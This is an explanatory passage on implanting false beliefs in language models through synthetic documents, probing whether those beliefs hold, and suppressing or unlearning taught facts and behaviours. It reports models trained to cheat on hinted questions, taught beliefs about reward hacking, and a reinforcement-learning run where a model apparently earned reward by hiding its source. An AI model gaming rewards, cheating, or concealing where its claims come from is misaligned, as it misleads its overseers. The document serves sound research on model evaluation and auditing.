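Here h is the list of activations at the end of the statement, and w and b are numbers fitted on statements known to be true or false. One simple way to choose w is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

The researchers fitted their probe on 200 statements about unrelated topics and applied it to the taught claims. It usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most implausible claims. However, this also happened when the claims were given in a prompt instead of taught with documents. Since prompted models abandoned the same claims under pressure, passing a standard truth probe is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

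In a stricter test, researchers looked for any direction in the activations that could separate taught falsehoods from truths. They taught 20 false and 20 true facts to a single 8-billion-parameter model and added 20 facts they had not taught. They fitted each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the taught falsehoods, but they missed every false event dated after the model's pretraining cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

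The model may still believe a claim that the probe can recognise. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have relied partly on features related to how normal or surprising something is. The researchers included the 20 true facts, taught through the same kind of documents, to keep the probe from simply detecting synthetic training. Without them, the probe identified more of the false events.

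### Claims that do not take hold

Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as inverse-cube gravity, failed most often. The models called them errors when asked to criticise a text, and often rejected them when comparing full descriptions of the true and false worlds. The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer in a two-option multiple-choice question before training on the documents. This explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's rating of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a much weaker predictor. An experimenter can check the probability before paying for 40,000 documents.

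Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the taught facts stayed level or rose with model size. The researchers had developed their method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which showed the strongest belief, so the method may suit that model better than others.

How deep a taught belief must be also depends on what the experimenter needs it to do. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts these tests to beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. After models were taught these beliefs through documents, training them on reward hacking still caused misbehavior in other areas.

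### When the model brings the fact up unasked

Training on thousands of documents about one subject also teaches a model to bring that subject up. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false account of how the drug Relyvrio was approved for the nerve disease ALS. When they asked it what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, it mentioned Relyvrio.

The model learns to bring up the taught subject because almost every training document discusses it, so the model can lower its loss by making that subject more probable everywhere. This habit appeared even in the model's activations on unrelated web text. The models named the taught subject about as often when asked what true information they had recently learned as when asked what false information they had learned, so the habit is not evidence of belief.

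Slocum and colleagues combined two remedies. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, which trains the model to write about other things. They also began every synthetic document with the same artificial marker and masked it, leaving it out of the loss like the prompt in supervised fine-tuning. The model can then learn that the subject is likely after the marker and carry on as before when the marker is absent.

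Together, these steps greatly reduced unprompted mentions and left most of the belief in place. Including the marker in the loss weakened the belief, and leaving out the web pages increased the mentions. The researchers also tried masking the first third of each document and using other openings, such as a summary, but found that the short marker gave the best balance. The models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training. Asking whether they had any surprising beliefs often revealed the taught claim, because so many of the documents had presented it as surprising. Anyone building a model to test auditors should remove such language from the documents.

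These remedies can also keep a model from using the fact when it is relevant. Højmark and Scheurer found that models could recall a fact when asked but did not use it in later tasks, so they dropped the marker and, in some experiments, the web pages. They also wrote documents closer to the intended test. For example, a model that had read that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not apply this when editing code, so the documents could instead describe what the regulators require when someone rewrites a TypeScript service. Closer documents make the model more likely to use the fact, but a correct decision is then weaker evidence that the fact carries over to situations the documents don't describe.

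### One model for any fact in the prompt

Large experiments are expensive because each claim requires forty thousand documents and a new training run. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would treat any claim as true if it appeared in a special tag in the prompt.

In the training examples, a tagged fact is followed by a document that assumes the fact is true, and the loss covers only the document. The model can therefore predict the document better by treating whatever is in the tag as true. Some examples use true facts. Others are ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, paired with the original model's answers so that the model learns to behave normally in these cases.

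To test the model, the researchers put a fact it had never trained on in the tag. They counted an answer as belief only if it was consistent with the fact and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning cited the tag or prompt as the source. On simple questions, this belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original 8-billion-weight model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about ten points.

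The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate after 4,000 training facts was about 0.6, compared with about 0.76 on the researchers' own facts. A 27-billion-parameter model followed the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but it usually cited its source, and at most 20% of its answers followed the fact without doing so.

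The beliefs were also weaker under push-back than those of models trained on documents about a single fact. In one test, the user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted it. Across 80 facts, the tag-trained model kept to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Beliefs about events after the end of the pretraining data were less reliable under push-back, although such events are easy to teach through documents. The model had no other knowledge of them, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

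Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for whole answers instead of training it on given text. An answer earned the reward only if it followed the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt. This raised the belief rate and increased persistence under push-back to 55%, but they warn that it also made their main measure harder to trust. They had defined belief partly by the absence of phrases like "the provided facts state", and then trained the model not to write them. A model could therefore earn the reward by hiding its source, without believing the fact any more than before.

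In an extreme case of this problem, a discarded run with a higher learning rate, the model produced almost no reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0. Sutradhar and Roger tested on other types of question, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a habit of not mentioning the prompt can carry over to those questions.

### Looking for disbelief with the Jacobian lens

The model's answers alone were no longer reliable evidence, so Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations with a Jacobian lens, a technique from the AI company Anthropic. The lens estimates which words the activations at a middle layer make the model more likely to write, whether or not it ever writes them. It multiplies the activations by a matrix that approximates that layer's effect on the final one, then converts the result into words with the model's normal output step.

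The researchers counted how many of the ten most strongly indicated tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count at the end of the tag, before the model began to answer.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
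| Trained on documents about one false fact | A false fact taught to another model | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

The tag-trained model showed no more sign of disbelief for false facts than for true ones. Refitting the lens on each trained model gave the same result, so the finding was not due to the original lens no longer working.

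But the training also reduced these signs for false statements it should not have affected. For another set, placed in the system prompt without the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Some of the low readings may therefore come from a general loss of sensitivity to falsehood. In the model trained without reinforcement learning, a fact's count from the lens was also unrelated to how often the model kept to that fact under push-back.

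### Blurring the line between true and false

A similar loss appears with truth probes. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online forum post, describes Llama models trained on documents about one false claim each and tested on 40 simple statements such as "Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*". The table gives the probability of truth that a probe assigned to the true and false statements in the 8-billion-parameter models.

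| Training material | Examples | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 40,000 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| A dwarf planet that does not exist | 60,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic that varies by location | 80,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Conversations about booking trips | 80,000 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary assistant conversations | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
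| Mathematics problems | 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

All three false claims narrowed the gap between scores for true and false statements, but two of the three control materials did not. In these models, nearly all the change came from lower scores for true statements. In models with 3 billion weights, the gap narrowed by 0.07 to 0.10, mainly because false statements scored higher.

Something other than falsehood may explain some or all of the effect. Correct mathematics problems narrowed the gap by 0.13, about as much as the false claims did on average. The experiment also had no control with synthetic documents about a true fact, so it cannot separate the effect of false content from that of thousands of similar documents. The probe is a less likely cause, since the effect persisted after refitting. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some further support,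 finding that probes refitted on 30 models fine-tuned to play different characters pointed in almost the same direction as the original probe.

Sutradhar and Roger measured a related confusion, between real and invented things, without using a probe. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional and measured how much more probability the models gave to "real" for real things than for invented ones, such as the mineral "orrenite". This difference was 0.938 in the original model and averaged 0.620 in models trained on documents about a single false fact. Those models still recognised real things, but the average probability they gave to invented things being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343. The tag-trained model did better, with a difference of 0.842.

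This is another reason to include invented names the model has never read about when testing a fact such as Zorvathine's melting. General ability can also decline. Højmark and Scheurer saw lower scores on standard tests, and one model drifted into random text in 2 to 10% of its answers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) notes that mixing the documents into pretraining avoids such side effects, but the developer has to repeat all the later training for every new version of the documents.

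## Why a memorised sentence often cannot be used in reasoning

A model that can recite the Zorvathine sentence, and that learned in pretraining how cold liquid nitrogen is, has both facts it needs for the vessel question, but it often answers incorrectly. Training on varied restatements makes this failure less common but doesn't explain it. Researchers have offered three explanations: the model may have learned only which words occur together, stored the fact in layers that its reasoning doesn't use, or tied the fact to a cue that ordinary questions lack.

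Models also struggle to combine facts they learned in pretraining. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes models that answer every single-step question correctly but fail to recall the second fact when one question requires both. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) asked three models two-step questions about facts from pretraining, and they answered only 51–54% correctly when they had to respond immediately. A taught fact that worked in half of such questions would therefore be about as usable as one learned in pretraining, but most taught facts do much worse.

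### Learning which words occur together

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. For example, Andoria's capital is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. They then wrote two sets of training texts about these facts.

| Training text | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain statements, in ten wordings | The capital city of Andoria is Copperton. |
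| Indirect references | Salton is red, Copperton is green, Greystone is blue and Pyrendi is yellow. The capital city of Andoria is green. |

A model can complete the plain statement by learning that "Copperton" tends to follow "capital" and "Andoria". To predict "green" in the second text, it has to connect Andoria with Copperton and then find Copperton's color. The colors change from passage to passage, so learning that Andoria goes with green doesn't help. The other indirect texts were multiple-choice questions, in which the model had to predict the letter next to the right city.

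To find out what each model had learned, the researchers compared probabilities:

comparison ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") ÷ p(another city | "The capital city of Andoria is")

negation ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") ÷ p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both ratios. After training on plain statements, the comparison ratio was high but the negation ratio was close to 1, so the model was about as likely to continue with "Copperton" whether or not the sentence was negated. After training on indirect references, both ratios were high, which rules out a general inability to handle the word "not" as the explanation.

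The models also differed on questions that required more than recall. These are the scores for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

| Question | Plain statements | Indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

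The third question has only two possible answers, so 65% is not far above guessing. The plain statements led to better results on the reversed question than the reversal curse would suggest, probably because several of the ten wordings put the answer first.

Ten wordings did not prevent the failure, but this does not necessarily contradict the benefit of varied restatements. All ten were statements that named both the subject and the answer, so the same pair of words was enough to complete each one. O'Neill and colleagues used examples that varied the request as well as the statement.

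Co-occurrence may not be the only difference between the two texts, though. The right city still appears in every indirect passage about its country, while the other cities change, so the two names go together more often than chance. The indirect texts also gave the model practice in choosing an answer from several candidates, which the plain statements did not. Training a model on predictions that depend on the fact clearly helps, but it is unclear from these results how much of the gain comes from removing co-occurrence. The gain was smaller on recent real facts from Wikipedia, where accuracy on questions that combined several facts was 27.4% before training, 61.3% after training on the original statements and 74.6% after training on indirect references.

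A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. To see which layers the answers depended on, Zhang, Li and Wu restored the trained weights to their pretrained values one layer after another, first from the bottom up and then from the top down. After training on plain statements, simple recall depended mainly on the middle layers. Multiple-choice answers, which require the model to use the fact, depended on the lowest third. After training on indirect references, recall depended on the lowest third too.

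This suggested a second remedy for when only plain statements are available. The researchers trained the model on the statements, reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their pretrained weights, and trained it on the same statements again. Accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.2% on the two-step questions about invented capitals and from 61.3% to 66.2% on the Wikipedia facts.

Resetting the upper layers seems to work because it raises the loss again after the model has memorised every sentence, so the lower layers continue to learn. Training only the lowest ten layers from the start gave 40.5% on the two-step questions, hardly better than ordinary training. Lower layers can evidently store co-occurrence too, so a fact's location alone doesn't determine whether the model can use it.

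### Storing the fact in the wrong layers

Dai and colleagues agree that location matters, but they look at the model's activations at each layer instead of its weights. They argue that training puts a new fact into the activations at early or late layers, while reasoning across several facts happens in the middle layers.

Researchers taught each model 1,000 biomedical or academic facts, each as a single question, then tested it on questions that combined two of those facts.

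| Use | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Which gene does the embryo express? | IGFBP3 |
| Training | Which drug targets IGFBP3? | Mecasermin |
| Test | Which drug targets the gene that the embryo expresses? | Mecasermin |

IGFBP3 does not appear in the test question, so the model has to supply this link itself. All six models recalled nearly all the individual facts but could rarely combine two of them.

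| | Biomedical facts | Academic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts recalled | 98.6–99.8% | 97.4–99.1% |
| Two-step questions | 7.8–18.2% | 4.6–8.2% |
| Two-step questions with the best patch | 31.6–54.2% | 18.2–31.0% |

The last row comes from a technique called self-patching, which tests whether a state at one layer would be more useful at another:

1. Give the trained model the two-step question and save its internal state for the subject, here "embryo", at every layer.
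2. Run the same question again. When the model reaches a chosen target layer, replace its state for "embryo" with the one saved from a different source layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the model now gives the right answer.
4. Repeat this for every combination of source and target layer.

The saved state comes from the same model processing the same question, so the patch adds no outside information. Yet it raised accuracy on two-step questions by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The most effective patches took a state from an early or late layer and placed it in a middle layer. Patches into late layers had no effect, presumably because the model had already moved the relevant information from the subject to the end of the question.

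These gains are upper bounds, because the researchers counted a question as recovered if any combination of layers produced the right answer, and only someone who already knows the answer can pick the patch that works. A model with 36 layers has 1,296 combinations, so some successes may also be luck. As a check, the researchers inserted the state for an unrelated subject, which raised one model's score from 11.4% to 18.4%, compared with 54.2% for self-patching. But they tried the unrelated state only once per layer, so this control had 36 chances instead of 1,296. A more convincing control used facts that Qwen2.5-7B had memorised but could not combine. Patching the subject's tokens recovered the answer 64% of the time, compared with 14% for a randomly chosen token.

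Dai and colleagues also tracked this process in runs that taught a model only the facts behind a single question. With LoRA, the models recalled these facts after about 10 passes. About a third eventually answered the two-step question as well, typically five or six passes later. Among the models that succeeded, at least one patch produced the right answer as soon as the model could recall the facts in 63% of Qwen runs and 73% of Llama runs. Without a patch, only 5% and 12% answered correctly at that point. As training continued, patches worked between more combinations of layers, until the model no longer needed one. In the other runs, the number of working combinations stopped growing before the model reached that stage. The researchers attribute this to the vanishing loss, which the resetting method was also meant to overcome.

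A question about several facts doesn't necessarily test reasoning. After teaching the models that ALB carries Acitretin and that ALB carries Propiolactone, Dai and colleagues also asked which gene carries both. Models answered 77–98% of such questions correctly without any patch. A model can answer by recalling either fact, so these scores are weak evidence of whether it can combine them.

### Repairing the internal state during training

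Patching requires changing the model's internal state while it runs, so the researchers built a similar effect into training. Their method, layer-wise representation self-distillation, adds a second term to the loss:

loss = loss on the answer + λ × ‖h(middle) − h(late)‖² ÷ ‖h(late)‖²

Here h(middle) is the subject's state halfway up the model's layers, h(late) is its state three quarters of the way up, and λ sets the strength of the new term. Training holds the late state fixed and moves the middle state towards it. The new term can stay above zero after the model has memorised the answers, so training can continue to change the weights.

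With λ = 1, accuracy on two-step questions rose in two Qwen models (from 8.5% to 16.6% and from 9.6% to 18.7%) and, by less, in two Llama models (from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%). Recall stayed at about 98%. The method beat ordinary training in all 12 pairs of runs, so the improvement is real, but it is much smaller than patching suggested was possible. In a pilot, pulling the middle state towards an earlier layer worked almost as well, raising accuracy from 10.2% to 15.9%. This fits the finding that early states can also help, but it means the method may not work mainly by moving a fact down from the late layers.

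In November 2026, Shi tried self-distillation on a different task and found no benefit. Shi changed facts about real subjects, such as making a person a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 30% accuracy in all three models. Self-distillation gave 23%, 11% and 25%, and one of the models then recalled only 7% of the unrelated facts it had known before. Shi trained on each change separately for 40 passes, so the added term may have been too strong for this setting. The method at least needs to be adjusted for each use.

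Shi's more specific explanation is that, to answer the second step, the model needs the internal state it normally has after reading the word "Japan". Fine-tuning instead teaches the model to produce that word near the end of its processing, too late for the second step to use it. Between 25% and 56% of the wrong answers just repeated the new fact, such as "Japan" when the correct answer was a head of state.

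To test this explanation, Shi saved the original model's state from the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the end of the phrase about the person's country. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 54%. Unlike self-patching, this insertion gives the model the answer to the first step, so the result shows that the model can still carry out the second step, but not that the taught fact was available in another layer.

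Shi's remedy trains the model to reach that state by itself. One added loss term moves the state at the end of phrases such as "the country of citizenship of" the person closer to the state produced by reading "Japan". Another keeps the states for other people's countries unchanged. After this training, the three models answered 71%, 62% and 63% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 51–54% using their own knowledge. They also improved on questions that referred to the country with a phrase not used in training.

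The same method worked for invented people linked to real places or objects, such as a person who works at a particular bridge. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the bridge. But the method copies a state the model already has for a familiar name. If a question linked two invented facts, the name connecting them would also be new, and the model would have no established state for the method to copy.

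Zhang, Li and Wu place usable facts in the lowest third of the layers, while the other two explanations focus on the middle. The findings may still be compatible, because changing the weights in a low layer alters the states in every layer above it. Resetting weights shows where training made the useful change, while patching shows where the model uses the result.

Having the model reason in written steps can also help, without any change to the weights. When Dai and colleagues asked three Qwen models to reason in two written steps, accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 7.8–12.4% to 13.2–39.0%. Writing down the linking fact lets the model read it as ordinary text before taking the second step. For the memory table, Li similarly suggests having the model recite the stored facts before reasoning from them. A test of whether a fact has lasted should therefore include composition questions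 both with and without written steps. A model that succeeds only with written steps still has the fact but can't use it in a single pass.

### Giving a memorised fact a usable cue

The third explanation comes from experiments in which Wu and colleagues had models memorise invented pairs joined by a meaningless marker. The marker acts as the cue for recall, and ordinary questions don't contain it. If the missing cue is the obstacle, the model needs to learn to treat an ordinary question as the same cue, but it shouldn't have to relearn every fact.

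In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B memorised 100 pairs, such as a book and its author, for each of five relations over 20 training passes. It then answered 36% of real questions correctly. One more pass over some of the pairs, with one or ten real wordings in place of the marker, raised accuracy considerably. The table gives accuracy on questions in wordings kept out of training.

| Pairs per relation in the second round | One training wording | Ten training wordings |
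|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 89% |
| 50 | 76% | 91% |
| 100 | 79% | 95% |

Training directly on one real wording was less effective, reaching at most 55%, and 52% after about 110,000 training tokens. Memorising the pairs with the marker for ten passes and then training on half of them with that same wording took about 105,500 tokens and reached 76%.

The model's internal states changed as this explanation predicts. Similarity between the state after the marker and the state after an unseen wording of the question rose from 0.58 to 0.71 in the second round. A similarity of 1 means that two states point in the same direction. Similarity to unrelated sentences stayed at 0.50. The new cue also worked in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese questions that kept the names in their original form, but the model could not recall the facts when the researchers translated the names too.

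The scores probably overstate how well the model understood the questions. Wu and colleagues let it write a fairly long answer and counted the answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere. After the second round, the model gave the right answer 97% of the time when given only the name of the person or book, with no question. Yet the probability of that answer immediately after the name was almost zero, so the model probably wrote the marker itself and then completed the memorised pair.

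Irrelevant text could also trigger recall. When the name came before small talk about the weather or weekend plans, the model gave the memorised answer 26% of the time, up from 3% before the second round. Each name also seems to have been the subject of only one fact, so a model could answer correctly from the name alone, regardless of whether the question asked for a mother or a school. A better test would teach several facts about each person and check that the model gives the right one.

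Another of their experiments shows that the memorised link contains little information about the relation, because later training could give the same stored pairs a second, false meaning. The model first memorised 100 pairs of mothers and children. The researchers then trained it on sentences stating, for 50 of the pairs, that the mother abused the child. The model extended this to the other 50 pairs, while still answering the original questions about mothers.

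This is consistent with the finding that repetition mainly teaches the wording. The first round tied recall to the marker, much as repeating a fixed sentence ties recall to its words, and the second round added a new cue. So repetition can store a link that the model can't yet use.

The result may not fully apply to a fixed sentence in ordinary language. When Wu and colleagues replaced the marker with a real wording and then trained on a different one, accuracy on unseen wordings fell noticeably. The first wording already had a meaning, and the second round of training seems to have partly overwritten the model's link to it. Someone who has taught a model "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below -10 °C" can't assume that training on a few questions about Tavolite will let the model use the Zorvathine fact under every wording.

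A usable cue also helps much less with reasoning than with direct questions. After the model memorised mother-child pairs, the researchers trained it on the reversed question for half of them, and its accuracy on the other half rose from 0 to only 26%. To test two-step questions, they had the model memorise who was whose mother, taught it where each child had studied, and asked where a given woman's child had studied. Accuracy was 14% without the memorisation stage and the same after 5, 10 or 15 passes of it. It reached 36% after 20 passes, but multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 16%, so the increase is weak evidence that memorisation helps. With both facts in the prompt, the model answered 95% of questions correctly. Wu and colleagues listed reasoning over several facts as an open question when they first published the work in July 2025, and these later results don't settle it.

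## Training the model to stop saying the sentence

A fact taught through one repeated sentence is largely tied to that sentence. Training the model to stop producing the sentence might therefore remove the fact too, or the model might still give the fact in answer to other questions. An experimenter can test this by teaching the fact, training the model not to recite the sentence, and then asking about the fact in wordings that did not appear in training.

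Training a model to stop reciting a fact requires suppression data, which pairs prompts about the fact with responses that leave it out. The methods come mostly from machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the effect of particular training data from a finished model. Unlearning has a stricter goal than suppression, since the model should behave as if it had never seen the data. But most unlearning methods also work by making certain text less likely, so we can learn about suppression from unlearning experiments too.

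### Kinds of suppression and their losses

The experimenter can train the model on one of four kinds of replacement response, or push down the old sentence without supplying a replacement.

| Kind | Prompt | New response | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another answer | Tell me a fact about Zorvathine. | Zorvathine is a silvery metal. | The model learns a new fact about Zorvathine. |
| "I don't know" | What makes Zorvathine melt? | I don't know. | The model refuses other questions too. |
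| The true statement | At what temperature should a cake bake? | 350 °F | The model learns a competing answer. |
| A denial | What makes Zorvathine melt? | Zorvathine does not melt when cooled. | The model sees words from the fact again. |
| Raised loss | Zorvathine is a metal that melts when | none | The model loses other abilities. |

A true statement can replace a false fact only when the fact is about something real, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F. The invented fact about Zorvathine has no true version.

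All four replacements use the ordinary loss on the new response:

loss = −log p(new response | prompt)

The old sentence does not appear in this loss, so it becomes less likely only because the probabilities at each position add up to 1. If training makes a response more likely to begin with "I", as in "I don't know", it becomes less likely to begin with "Zorvathine". But the loss has no term for what the model would write after "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when", so nothing directly lowers the probability of "cooled" at that point.

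Raising the loss on the old sentence, a method called gradient ascent, acts on every word of it:

loss = log p(old sentence | prompt)

This loss is the usual one with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the sentence less likely. When the probability of the Zorvathine phrase falls from 0.684 to 0.001, the loss falls from −0.38 to −6.91. The loss has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it while the changes to the weights damage everything else.

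Negative preference optimization, one of the methods that Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, compare, reduces this problem. Its loss depends on p, the current probability of the old response, and p₀, its probability before suppression:

loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(p / p₀)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

The setting β controls how quickly the pressure eases. With β = 1, the pressure on log p is 2p / (p + p₀). It starts at 1, the same as in gradient ascent, and drops to 0.18 once the old response is a tenth as likely as before.

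Direct preference optimization trains on the old and new responses together:

loss = −(1/β) log σ(β log(p_new / p₀_new) − β log(p_old / p₀_old))

The loss in this method depends only on the difference in likelihood between the two responses, so the model can lower it by making the old response less likely, even if the new one becomes no more likely. Yoon and colleagues found that this method and plain "I don't know" training stopped the unwanted answers sooner than gradient ascent or negative preference optimization did, but that the answers came back more readily with retraining.

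### Immediate effect, durability and retained ability

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, use the term "suppression data" for data that targets behaviors rather than facts. They first trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by picking a wrong option when a hint pointed to it, such as a remark that a senior researcher had chosen it. The suppression data kept the hints but paired them with honest reasoning and the right answer.

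The evaluation of suppression measures how far the behavior drops immediately, how well it stays down during further training, and how much general ability the model retains. The main measure is the share of correctly answered questions on which adding the hint makes the model switch to the planted wrong answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, ordinary fine-tuning on the suppression data cut this share from 70.3% to 5.9%. The share rose to 11.1% after further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The model kept its general ability, with accuracy without hints at 45.5% while it was cheating, 57.2% after suppression and 54.1% after the unrelated training.

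Results from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, show most clearly why that last criterion matters. Gradient ascent cut its cheating from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest rate of any method, but its accuracy on questions with hints was only 0.7%. The model had stopped following the hints without starting to give the right answers.

The criteria apply equally well to facts, except that a model can also express a fact in other words. A model that no longer completes the Zorvathine sentence meets the criterion of immediate effect, but it may still retain the fact that the metal melts in the cold.

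### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are made up. An experimenter makes four copies of one model and teaches two of them a set of invented facts. She then trains one taught copy and one untaught copy on the same suppression data, and tests all four on the prompts from that data and on new prompts about the same facts.

| Model | Correct on suppressed prompts | Correct on new prompts |
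|---|---|---|
| Taught | 97% | 60% |
| Taught, then suppressed | 1% | 41% |
| Never taught | 1% | 2% |
| Never taught, then suppressed | 0% | 2% |

The difference between 41% and 2% shows that the suppressed model kept something from the teaching. Suppression data can reveal the facts, because a denial such as "Zorvathine does not melt when cooled" would suggest an answer to a model that had never heard of the metal. But the untaught copy that went through suppression also scored only 2%, so neither such hints nor lucky guesses can explain the 41%.

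The fall from 60% to 41% shows that suppression also affected prompts outside its own data. It removed 19 of the 58 points that teaching had added. The model may have lost some of the facts, but it may also have learned to refuse. Suppose that 30 of every 100 answers are now "I don't know", and that the model never refused before suppression. It would then be right in 41 of the 70 cases where it tries to answer, or 59%, close to the earlier 60%. A multiple-choice test, which leaves no room for refusal, would help show whether the facts are gone.

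General damage to the model could cause the same fall in accuracy. To check for this, the experimenter can teach extra facts and leave them out of the suppression data. If accuracy on those facts also drops from 60% to 41%, the fall has little to do with suppressing particular facts. The experimenter can also supply untaught facts in the prompt, as O'Neill and colleagues did, to test whether the model has become worse at answering questions in general.

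The suppression may also have been too narrow for the 41% to show that the facts withstood a serious attempt to remove them. If the data contain only the request "Tell me a fact about Zorvathine", the model can reach a low loss by learning a new response to that request. Its answer to "What happens to Zorvathine below -10 °C?" may not change because the training didn't target that answer.

One test is to suppress more and more wordings while keeping a final set of questions out of all training. If accuracy on that set falls from 41% towards 2% as the number of suppressed wordings rises from one to thirty, the facts survived because the original suppression was too narrow. If accuracy stays near 41%, the facts are stored in a form that suppressing particular wordings does not reach. A quicker check that needs no new training is to sort the new prompts by how many words they share with the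 suppressed ones. If the suppression was narrow, accuracy should have fallen most on the prompts that share the most words.

### Losing the sentence pattern but keeping the answer

Unlearning researchers often encounter narrow suppression. *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that appear to have forgotten something when given the original prompt but reproduce it when given related ones. Yoon and colleagues suggest that this happens because of which words the training makes less likely.

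The researchers started with a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on all of TOFU, a public dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made the model unlearn ten of the authors, then gave it each author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One answer in the training data begins with "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", gives the date of birth, and ends with "is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti".

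Most of that answer is a pattern that recurs with small changes across authors, and only the name is the fact to forget. The researchers therefore measured the loss on the two parts separately:

loss ratio = average loss on the pattern ÷ average loss on the name

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means training was making the pattern unlikely faster than it was making the name unlikely. Every example lowers the probability of much the same pattern, while only the examples about one author lower the probability of a given name. Once the pattern is unlikely enough, the model never reaches the point in the sentence where the name would come.

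To test whether the model still retained the names, the researchers gave it each answer up to the word "is" and let it continue. It produced the correct full name about 90% of the time, even after it had largely stopped producing such answers by itself. There were ten authors to forget, so that is probably nine names. The model is very unlikely to have guessed an invented full name exactly, so the link to the name had survived.

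However, the test supplied the opening words of the trained sentence, so the model only had to finish a sentence it had memorised. A model could do this without being able to give the name in any other context. The result shows that suppression can stop a model from starting a sentence without removing its ability to finish it. A different opening, such as "Readers in Kuwait know this author as", would better test whether the model can use the fact.

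Varying the questions in the unlearning data largely removed the problem. GPT-4o rewrote them in many forms, while the answers stayed the same. One version mentions that a person born in Kuwait City on a certain day became an author, then asks "do you know who it was?" When given the opening, the model now gave the name 30% of the time after 25 unlearning steps and never at the later steps tested. It also kept more of its other knowledge, partly because forgetting took fewer steps when the questions varied. On questions about the 190 authors it was supposed to remember, its answers had an overlap of 0.41 with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions.

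He and colleagues address a similar weakness in training that suppresses behaviors. Their method cuts off a cheating response partway, lets the model continue from there, and rewards it for reaching the right answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, this reduced cheating to 2.0%, compared with 5.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, and cheating rose only to 4.1% after the unrelated training. An experimenter could do the same with a fact by starting some responses with "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when" and training the model to continue with something other than the taught answer. This would suppress the answer as well as the opening.

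### Other phrasings and the order of training

Whether suppression spreads from one phrasing to another can depend on what the model learned earlier and in what order. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) paired each of 40 unsafe requests with one refusal and two differently worded replies that complied. They trained copies of a 3-billion-weight Llama model on the three types of response in six different orders, then applied gradient ascent to one of the compliant wordings and tracked the probabilities of all three.

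After ten passes, only the targeted wording had become less likely in four of the six copies. In the other two, both compliant wordings had become less likely than the refusal. All six copies had seen the same data and gone through the same unlearning, so the order of training alone determined whether the second wording was also suppressed. The experiment used one small model and tested replies to unsafe requests rather than facts, so the four-to-two split is not a reliable estimate for facts. It does show that a single run of a suppression experiment can give a misleading result.

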